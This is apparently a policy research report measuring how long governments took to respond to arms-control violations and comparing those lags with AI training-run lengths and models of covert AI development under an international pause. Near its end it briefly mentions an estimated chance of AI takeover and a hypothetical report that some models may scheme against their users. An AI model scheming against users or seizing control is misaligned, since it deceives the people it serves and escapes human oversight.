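The looser definition, which counts partial results, cuts the share of cases unresolved after six years by more than half. It doesn't change the share unresolved after one year, because the partial results also took more than a year. The early figures fall only if one also counts Syria's promise to disarm as a result and measures Taiwan's response time from when Washington acted. Even then, 60 percent of the cases were unresolved after six months and after a year.

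Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, a result of 80 percent would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. They are not a random sample, and six come from three countries.

### Why long disputes are easier to find

Historians know most about long disputes because those leave more records. A six-year argument over a radar leaves memoranda, hearings and memoirs, while a problem that two officials settle in one conversation may leave a single cable.

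Long disputes are also more likely than short ones to be open at any given time. Suppose two disputes begin every year, one lasting six years and the other six months. On average, 6 long disputes and 0.5 short ones would be open at once. An observer who counted only open disputes would conclude that about 92 percent of disputes are long, although half are short.

The ten cases probably have both problems. Correcting for them would require a full list of compliance disputes, including the dull ones, and governments have rarely published such lists.

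### Disputes that diplomats settled in private

A partial list of disputes exists for the SALT I agreements of 1972, which were the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement capping long-range missile launchers. The State Department described the disputes in a July 1979 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted in *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

One dispute concerned a plain breach. The Soviet Union was allowed to put more missiles on submarines if it dismantled older launchers. By early 1976 it was due to have dismantled 51, but 41 were unfinished. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans could complain, and predicted that the work would be done by June 1. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. They met the date and kept to the limit on sea trials, so the breach lasted at most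 a few months after the United States noticed it, and the limit stopped the Soviet Union from gaining much in the meantime.

A second dispute concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet antiaircraft missile. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing antiaircraft equipment for use against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight, and it raised the matter in early 1975. The Soviet side denied any prohibited testing, but the activity stopped soon afterward. Most of the delay therefore came before the United States complained.

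In a third case, the United States was the accused. In 1973 it began putting shelters of about 2,700 square feet over its Minuteman missile silos during building work, and the Soviet Union objected that these blocked its satellites' view. The United States insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather. It cut their size almost in half in early 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979, about six years after it began.

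The commission's rules barred publication of its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed, and Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, called it a "silent service". Outsiders know about these disputes largely because the senators were debating the next treaty, SALT II. They heard the evidence in secret in September 1979 and published it that November.

If the ten cases leave out just seven violations that ended within a year, adding them would lower the share that lasted longer from 80 percent to 47. Seven omissions are plausible over half a century of arms control. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a list of eight American complaints and five Soviet ones, but few of them concerned clear violations. In one, the United States took from 1973 to early 1977 to satisfy itself that some suspicious new silos were command posts, which the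 agreement allowed.

The government's account also came from an administration that wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press article in the CIA's files, mentions a charge missing from an earlier official report. Some Defense Department analysts counted 64 Soviet missile submarines, two above the limit, while others replied that the extra two had not yet gone on patrol.

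*Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States*, an assessment of how well the country could monitor SALT II, credits American pressure in the commission with stopping the growth of Soviet concealment. The dates make this uncertain, because Graybeal says the United States first raised compliance issues in the commission in early 1975, and the State Department says the concealment no longer seemed to be expanding by then.

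A quiet settlement can also mean that one side has decided not to pursue the matter. START barred the parties from adding warheads to existing types of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. New types were supposed to look different, and this one did not, so the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the missile's container. Podvig and Woolf write that the missile would normally have counted as a violation, arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have. Washington apparently made a political decision not to press the issue. The two governments settled the matter within the year, but Russia kept the missile. On the strict definition, this would be another unresolved case.

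### Violations that nobody detected

A violation that stays secret has no date of detection, so it can't appear in the table. Including such cases would lengthen the detection lags and raise the share of all violations that never drew a response, but it would not change the response lags.

Baker gives reasons to think that few countries have built nuclear weapons without anyone finding out. States want the bomb partly for deterrence and prestige, and they get neither from a secret bomb. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New leaders also tend to expose their predecessors' programs.

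This argument is weaker for weapons that are more useful when hidden. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while belonging to the treaty that banned them, until defectors exposed the program. The treaty had no inspectors, so without the defectors the program might still be missing from the record.

### Slow responses to slow threats

Some governments took years to respond because they could safely wait. As Podvig and Woolf explain, American and Russian negotiators normally design their treaties to leave enough time for a response, in line with Nitze's standard. Several treaties also did little more than confirm the forces that each side planned to have anyway, so exceeding the limits would have brought little military benefit. A long lag under such a treaty may show that its safety margin worked, so we cannot infer from it how quickly the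 same officials would have acted in an emergency.

Low urgency could explain the slow responses to the Krasnoyarsk radar and, less convincingly, the 9M729 missile. It can't explain the lack of an effective response to North Korea in 2003, when bombs seemed only months away. Urgency seems to make a fast response possible without making it likely.

### Baker's more favorable record

Baker reaches a more encouraging result by asking whether verification systems detected serious violations, and whether they did so before the violators benefited. The three systems without a known major failure are IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections and satellites used to verify the INF and START treaties, and the worldwide sensor network for nuclear tests, which detected all six North Korean tests.

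The 9M729 missile is the main test of the second system. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, because the United States probably discovered the missile before it gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage. Five years after the public accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100, less than a fifteenth as many intermediate-range missiles as the Soviet Union once had. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the discovery came from satellites and other intelligence.

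This is an important qualification to the survival figures. The table records only how long violations went unresolved, and a violation can remain unresolved for seven years and still bring the violator little. Even the weaker safeguards did fairly well when judged by what violators gained. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT, and none acquired one before leaving the treaty.

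But Baker calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work. No state is known to have tried to build a secret plant to make bomb material while the protocol applied to it. The IAEA can also be slow to resolve its doubts. For 2021, it had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both a standard safeguards agreement and a protocol.

The review covers only detection, so it credits ordinary safeguards with catching North Korea's false plutonium declaration in 1992, 14 years before the country's first nuclear test.

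## How long AI training runs last, beside the historical delays

Companies have usually trained their largest AI models in about three months. To stop a covert training run before it ended, governments would have to act much faster than they did in most of the arms control cases.

### Measured durations

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, measured how long developers had spent training frontier language models, which it defined as those among the five largest by training computation when they came out. It fitted a trend to the 38 such models released since 2020 with estimates of training time, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate it doubles roughly every two years.

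Epoch AI also publishes a longer list of notable models, which includes these:

| Model and developer | Published | Training time | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 64 days | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Falcon-180B, Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 days | 3.8 × 10^24 |
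| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, Meta | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3, xAI | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| EXAONE 4.0, LG | July 2025 | 133 days | 2.7 × 10^24 |

Among the very largest models, training time seems to have grown mostly before 2023. If it had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year after GPT-4, a run in early 2025 would have taken about 180 days. Grok 3 took 90 days, although it used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4, because its developer used more and faster chips instead of more time. The two longest runs in the table used far less computation than GPT-4, presumably because their developers had fewer chips.

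Some of these figures are uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces the estimate for GPT-4, 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips, to leaked data. Newer figures are scarce because leading companies rarely publish them. In November 2026, gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, wrote in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates of the length of the largest runs are usually three to four months. Longer runs may not be necessary while the supply of chips is growing so quickly. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity the AI industry adds each quarter doubles every nine months, and a run of a given size takes about half as long on twice as many chips.

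A run can also last three months without being very large. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model trained on a Swiss supercomputer, estimates that training the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That run used almost seven times the computation that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow, on fewer than half the number of chips that satellites can reliably detect.

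### Why very long runs may not pay

Epoch AI also estimated how long a run can last before it becomes a poor use of money. A developer with a fixed budget that needs a model in 24 months can buy chips now and train for the whole period, or wait and train for a shorter time with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that each year, the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 and better algorithms triple what each unit of computation achieves. After a year's wait, each month of training therefore achieves about four times as much.

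| Wait before starting | Length of run | Progress per month | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 1 | 24 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4.05 | 49 |
| 15.4 months | 8.6 months | 6.0 | 52 |
| 21 months | 3 months | 11.6 | 35 |

The developer does best with a run of 8.6 months. If the deadline is T, the start is S and progress per month grows exponentially with the start date at rate g, total progress is proportional to (T − S)e^(gS). This is largest when the run lasts 1/g. Here g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, so 1/g is 0.715 years. Uncertainty about the growth rates gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI calculated that if training times kept growing on trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

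The limit depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) put it at 14 to 15 months in *The longest training run*, the original version of the argument, because they assumed slower progress in algorithms. The paper also gives limits of 3.55 years if only hardware improves and about two and a half months if hardware, algorithms and budgets all improve.

One reader of *The longest training run* objected that a company could start early and later move its partly trained model to new hardware, so it would lose less by not waiting. Epoch AI partly agrees. It thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run, so it left growing budgets out of its main 2025 estimate. It still counts hardware progress, because whenever a developer buys chips, it gives up the chance to buy better ones later.

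The calculation also treats progress as smooth, but new chips arrive in jumps, so waiting a few months may bring no better hardware. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to change the result much. But developers have mostly stopped at around three months, which suggests that the limit doesn't determine their choice. They may care more about releasing a model before their competitors do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a simpler limit of one year and projects that frontier runs will reach it around 2029 if current trends continue.

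A state that was breaking an agreement might accept a longer run, since the limit is only the point beyond which a run becomes worse value for money. If the state had a fixed stock of hidden chips and could not buy better ones, only algorithms would improve while it waited, and the same formula would give a limit of about 11 months. Faster research, on the other hand, would shorten the limit, to under five months if algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold.

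### The response lags measured in training runs

Dividing each historical response lag by three months and by nine months gives how many consecutive training runs of that length would have fit into it. A plus sign again marks an unresolved case.

| Case | Response lag | Three-month runs | Nine-month runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | 34 years+ | 136+ | 45+ |
| North Korea's enrichment | 24 years 4 months+ | 97+ | 32+ |
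| Iran's enrichment | 13 years 5 months | 54 | 18 |
| Syria's chemical weapons | 11 years 8 months+ | 46+ | 15+ |
| 9M729 missile | 7 years 7 months+ | 30+ | 10+ |
| Iran's undeclared sites | About 7 years+ | 28+ | 9+ |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 6 years 10 months | 27 | 9 |
| Taiwan's plutonium plant | About 4 years | 16 | 5 |
| Al Kibar reactor | 6 months | 2 | 0.7 |
| Libya's centrifuges | 12 weeks | 0.9 | 0.3 |
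| Missiles in Cuba (not a violation) | 13 days | 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| South Africa's test site (not a violation) | 10 days | 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

Of the ten violations, only Libya's drew an effective response before a three-month training run would have finished, with about a week to spare. Israel's strike on Al Kibar would have come three months after such a run ended. Both responses would have come before the end of a nine-month run, but the other eight cases each lasted at least five times that long.

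These figures assume that other governments detect the run on its first day. If detection took a month, a three-month run would leave them two months to respond.

Some existing procedures are fast enough on paper. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention should take about eight and a half days plus travel, but no state has ever used one. The snapback procedure for Iran takes at most 65 days, but it ends in sanctions, which do not stop a training run. At the IAEA, waiting for the Board's next regular meeting could alone take as long as the whole run.

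### Work before and after the run

The training run may be the wrong period to compare with the historical delays, because a project to train a large model starts before the run and ends after it. Other governments could detect the project at any point in that time.

Developers carry out many experiments before they commit to a final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. Both had disclosed their spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from the computation used to train their released models. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that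 the companies never released.

A small share of spending can still be a large share of the time, however, because companies can run many experiments at once. Many experiments are also small enough that they might be legal under an agreement that limits only large runs. A violator may not need them anyway. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns what works from the leaders could repeat their results for a fraction of the original cost. A state that had been among the leaders before an agreement would still have its engineers and their notes.

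Construction is easier to see. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data center. But a state that already had large data centers for running permitted models could use those instead of building new ones.

After the main computation ends, developers still train the model on narrower tasks, often by rewarding it for good answers, and then test it. The 90 days for Apertus cover only the first and largest part of its training. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement, though a government in a hurry could start using the model sooner.

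A project that takes 4 to 12 months of construction, 3 to 9 months of training and 1 to 3 months of finishing work would give other governments 8 to 24 months to respond if they detected it when construction began. This is much longer than three months, but it hardly changes the comparison with the historical record. Even with 24 months, only the responses to Libya and Al Kibar would have been in time. If partial results count, so would the removal of Syria's declared chemicals and Iran's 2003 promise to suspend enrichment, which both came about 14 months after detection.

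### How a trained model differs from a weapon

Governments had plenty of time to respond in several of the arms control cases because the violator still needed years to finish a radar, deploy a missile or make a bomb from a reactor's plutonium.

A state doesn't need to build a factory or form army units to use a trained model. The chips that trained the model can run it as soon as training ends, and its developer can use it without announcing it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies already have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. Other governments might therefore see no sign that the violator had begun to benefit.

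A violation of an agreement on AI training is also harder to undo. The United States could watch by satellite as the Soviet Union took down its radar, and nobody could have hidden a second one. A model is a file that can fit on a portable drive. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a state deleted such a file in front of inspectors, they could not be sure that no copies remained. The state would also keep whatever the model had already produced, such as research results or a list of weaknesses in other countries' software.

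Responders still have some leverage after the training run ends, because the model can't be used without chips. A state that lost its large data centers could no longer run thousands of copies, so switching off or seizing its chips could remove much of its advantage, though not all of it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings, and those chips have enough memory to run one copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

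In ordinary competition, a model soon loses its value as rivals release better ones. An agreement would slow the rivals that obeyed it, so a violator's lead could last longer than any company's lead does today. The missile cases offer no close parallel, because the United States was free to improve its other weapons while it argued with Russia.

### What a year's delay now means

How much a delay matters also depends on how much AI improves in the meantime. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how fast AI is improving. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between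 March 2024 and October 2025.

The central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, so a year's delay in responding would now allow about 23 months of progress at the earlier pace. A six-month delay, as at Al Kibar, would allow about 11. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Across that range, a year's delay would allow 13 to 35 months of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

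The earlier pace was already fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, just after the start of METR's comparison period. Compared with the pace before April 2024, a year's delay might matter even more than METR's figure suggests, although the two studies use different indexes.

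Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leading country kept to an agreement while a follower that far behind secretly continued at full speed, the follower could catch up in about seven months. Only two of the ten responses took less time.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. A violator that finished a strong model could therefore use it to develop the next one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how large this help must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

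1. Capabilities depend on both the amount of computation and the quality of the methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must get four to nine times as much done.
3. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so by now the figure may be about ten.

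Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra warns that such gains could compound very quickly.

A hidden project would benefit less, because it would be short of chips. Under Cotra's assumption that chips and researchers' work matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. A project with ten times the usual research output per person but a hundredth of the usual chips for experiments would improve its methods at about a third of the normal speed.

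## Models of the time available to respond under an AI agreement

How quickly governments must respond to a covert training run depends on how soon the violator would catch up with or pass the leading country. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes the most explicit calculation in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026. In Gan's baseline, the leader has at most a year to respond, and less as time passes. Other researchers think a hidden project would need a decade or more to become dangerous, because it would have so few chips.

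### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months, while continuing research on how to make it safe. The follower then restarts its program in secret.

The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's discoveries. If it is 30 units behind and gains 5 units a month, 1 from research and 4 from copying, it takes about 12 months to catch up once the leader stops. It would take six months at a constant 5 units a month, but the follower has less left to copy each month as the gap narrows. If copying closes a share δ of the gap each month (here 4/30), and u is the initial ratio of copying to research (here 4), the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ.

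The six-month and 12-month figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts. The group estimated that the United States led China by 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. To fit both figures, Gan has to assume that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody has measured. A simpler version of the model gives a share of 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

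The leader keeps its lead if

min(D + L, R) < T

Here D is the time taken to detect the cheating, L is the time then taken to respond, R is the time left in the agreed pause, and T is the follower's catch-up time. R is usually long enough to ignore.

### Why the time shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret program that starts later therefore has more computing power, while the leader's AI is no better than before.

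| Month of the pause in which the follower starts cheating | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

A deadline that is adequate at first can thus become too late. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the follower has already overtaken the leader, though a ten-month delay would have been short enough if the cheating had begun at the start.

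The AI Futures Project similarly worries that the computing power that builds up under an agreement, which it calls "dry tinder", could let AI advance very fast if the agreement collapsed. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls only because the stock of chips grows, so an agreement that also froze the stock would keep the time constant.

### When both countries would still comply

A country that could cheat may decide that cheating isn't worth it. To find out when, Gan gives each country a payoff for each outcome. Survival is worth 1 unit. Control over the future is worth 4 units, which the countries share equally unless one of them wins outright. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 units from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

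| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the other responds too late or not at all | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

When both pause, for example, each has a 90 percent chance of receiving 3 units and pays 0.2, which leaves 2.5. The rest of the argument has four steps:

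1. A cheater gains 0.7 if the other country doesn't catch it in time. If the other country does, it restarts its own program, and the cheater ends up in a race and loses 1.5. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.
2. Monitors discover cheating at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. Their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when mw is 0.383.
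3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 units it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056.
4. The response window w must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months.

With no delay between a finding and the response, the window equals the catch-up time, which falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

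In this model, a country caught cheating does worse than if it had complied, because a race is bad for both countries. Iklé worried that it would merely break even. A 32 percent chance of being caught makes cheating worse than complying on average, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. To cut that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause, monitors would need to make 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

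The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which it may not be. If the follower cheated for all 36 months and the leader restarted only on schedule, the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead before then.

### Adding a delay before the response

The 18.9-month figure assumes that the leader restarts as soon as monitors find the cheating. The model also has no false alarms, and every finding is public, so nobody disputes the evidence. These assumptions remove most of the stages that took so long in the arms control cases.

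Gan also gives results for delays of one and two months. The rows below for three and six months are this report's own estimates, made by adding the delay to the critical window and interpolating between the published catch-up times.

| Delay between a finding and the restart | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which both would comply | The same, with monitoring at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
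| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 month | 7.89 months | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| 2 months | 8.89 months | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| 3 months | 9.89 months | About 7.3 | About 20.9 |
| 6 months | 12.89 months | Never | About 8.9 |

A three-month delay is realistic even for a government that decides at once, since its companies would need about that long to train a large new model. That delay would cut the life of the agreement by more than half. With a six-month delay, the agreement fails from the first day, because the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. Even at the start, the baseline allows a delay of at most about 5.1 months (12 minus 6.89).

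The closest equivalent to this delay in the arms control cases is the time from detection to the choice of a countermeasure, excluding the years the countermeasure then took to work. Governments chose within 5.1 months in three of the ten violations: Libya's centrifuges, North Korea's enrichment and Syria's chemical weapons, the last only just. Israel took about six months to choose its response to Al Kibar, and the choice took at least a year and a half in the other cases. Governments did better by this measure than by full response lag, but most would still have responded too late under the model's baseline.

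### Restarting compared with making a violator stop

The modeled response should be quicker than most historical responses because a government can restart its own program without the violator's cooperation or a Security Council vote. Its companies would still have their chips and most of their engineers. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it argues that the United States could safely slow down alone for a while, because the country could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

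Such a response might still be delayed. In the 9M729 case, the United States waited about six years to begin missile research that the INF Treaty allowed. An AI agreement could also add a legal delay. If the leader had to observe the 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the follower could catch up before the notice period ended. A treaty meant to work as Gan describes would need to let a party suspend its obligations as soon as it found a serious breach.

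Restarting also doesn't end the violation. It can protect the leader's position, but it brings back the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is then 40 percent, compared with 10 percent when both countries comply.

A threat to restart is therefore credible only if leaders would rather race than wait. In the baseline they would, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Gan also tried a more dangerous version, based on an example in which the AI Futures Project put the chance of an AI takeover at 75 percent if development continued at full speed. In this version, a race between two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safer, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

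If AI is much less dangerous, the agreement fails for a different reason. If the 75 percent is lowered to 25 percent, avoiding a race is worth so little to the countries that they would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1.

Gan's response is therefore least useful to governments that expect an AI race to end in disaster. They would have to make the violator stop, and that kind of response took years in the arms control cases.

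### Which assumptions matter most

| Change to Gan's baseline | Last month in which both would comply |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The stock of chips doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |
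| The follower has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
| The leader might cheat too, and needs a 12-month lead to win | 12.4 |
| AI progress at full speed takes twice as long | 19.1 |

The finding that the response window shrinks during the pause is more reliable than the dates, because it holds in every version of the model that has a window at all. The dates depend heavily on the cost of monitoring and the value of control, and Gan says no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control. The model also assumes that the number of chips would keep growing at the same rate whatever the countries agreed.

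A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, a case that matters because rivals may become more alike. An agreement could work at first if monitoring cost half as much, but a delay of little more than a month before the response would prevent that.

### The case that a hidden project would need years

The follower in Gan's model secretly resumes its whole normal program, but a real violator could probably hide only a small part of its computing power. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, relies on this. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They track the production of new chips, locate the existing ones and put nearly all of them in data centers that the other side can audit. AI keeps improving under a shared limit until 2035, when both countries pause development at about the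 level of top human experts. They resume it in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" before its AI could improve itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario's text and is sympathetic to it.

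The decade and Gan's 12 months measure different things. Gan's figure is the time the follower takes to reach the level at which the leader paused. Most of that progress comes from copying, because the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's chips would allow. Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy and moves at about 13 percent of the leader's normal speed, so it would need seven or eight months to make the progress that the leader could make in one.

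A small hidden project might therefore match a paused leader within a year or so but still need many years to get far ahead. Whether governments have to prevent it from catching up, or only from getting far ahead, depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, the permitted models are available to everyone, so a violator would gain little by matching them. Matching the leader would already be a gain if the agreement preserved one country's lead.

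The decade is also uncertain. After the AI Futures Project announced the plan, a member of the group wrote in the discussion that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would not give much advantage under Plan A, but might if the world dismantled its chip industry and paused for decades. By 2040, such a project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times better and be a few years from automating AI research, with nobody else close. The member added that it wasn't obvious how this would go.

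A commenter replied that spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of discovering such a project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years. The commenter gave little evidence for either figure. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose team wrote the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, knew of no good estimates of how long chips last.

### How many chips might escape monitoring

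The same researcher at MIRI wrote that nobody knows how many chips would remain unmonitored under the draft treaty, but guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The number should fall over time as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

Two other estimates suggest that the upper part of this range is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers working mostly from public information had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to small companies and unknown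 owners.

The two figures show how incomplete the count of chips would be on the day an agreement began. They don't measure what would go uncounted under a treaty, because a government that had agreed to declare its chips would have to account for smuggled ones too, and inspectors could demand records that outside researchers never see.

The times below are how long each stock of chips would need to repeat the training of Grok 3, the largest run in Epoch AI's list above. They assume that all the chips work together at 40 percent of full speed.

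| H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Time to repeat Grok 3's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | MIRI, low guess | 2 years 10 months |
| 100,000 | The example in the Plan A discussion | 3.4 months |
| 500,000 | MIRI, high guess | 3 weeks |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI, median estimate of smuggling | 16 days |

Repeating Grok 3's training run could therefore take weeks or years, depending on the number of chips. The shorter times are optimistic for a violator, since chips scattered across different sites are hard to use for one run. Grok 3 also dates from early 2025, so repeating it would not bring a violator close to the best models of late 2026. To overtake those models, a hidden project would also have to run many experiments.

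There is disagreement about how much a shortage of chips would hold back those experiments. The MIRI post cites early research which found that about two-thirds of the recent improvements in AI methods it examined were developed with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. On that basis, limits on chips would block only about a third of such work. But many improvements also need testing at large scale before anyone can rely on them, which would be much harder for a hidden project.

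MIRI's team therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips. A researcher on the team guesses that algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the 500 most important people stopped working on them, assuming that humans still do most of the research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already contributes a great deal, so a hidden project might depend less on top researchers than the team hoped.

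As algorithms improve, training a dangerous model also takes fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would become impossible before the other two tasks in enforcing a limit on computing power, which are tracking new chips and watching known data centers.

### Whether leaders would act on the evidence

Even a decade is enough only if governments use it, and they have had more than two decades to respond to North Korea. The optimistic view at MIRI is that leaders who believed superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone would go to extreme lengths to stop it, demanding whatever inspections they needed ("verification at gunpoint") and using sanctions or force against a country that refused. The team admits that leaders do not hold this belief today.

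Shared alarm about AI would probably shorten the decision stage, but alarm about North Korea in 2003 did not produce a response that worked. A government that feared AI would also have to be sure that a particular data center was training a forbidden model before risking war.

An essay from Algorism, a project that promotes a code of conduct for people and AI systems, argues that Plan A is weakest at this point. "Evidence does not enforce itself" because somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is a clerical error or a sign of a secret project. In Plan A's disaster scenarios, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies, and leaders persuade themselves that the risk is small. The essay proposes a set of commitments, such as telling the truth even when it hurts the speaker. These would do little to restrain a leader who had already decided to ignore a warning.

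Britain's navy did much the same in 1936, when it accepted Germany's false figures for the Bismarck. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a modern equivalent, in which every delay has a precedent in the arms control record. An Indian company publishes a vague account of a new training method, and academics write to an understaffed American agency to say that the model seems smarter than it should. By the time the regulators have talked, European and American companies have copied the method. A report then suggests that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme against their users. Another month passes before the agency calls the president, who is busy with a war in the Middle East.

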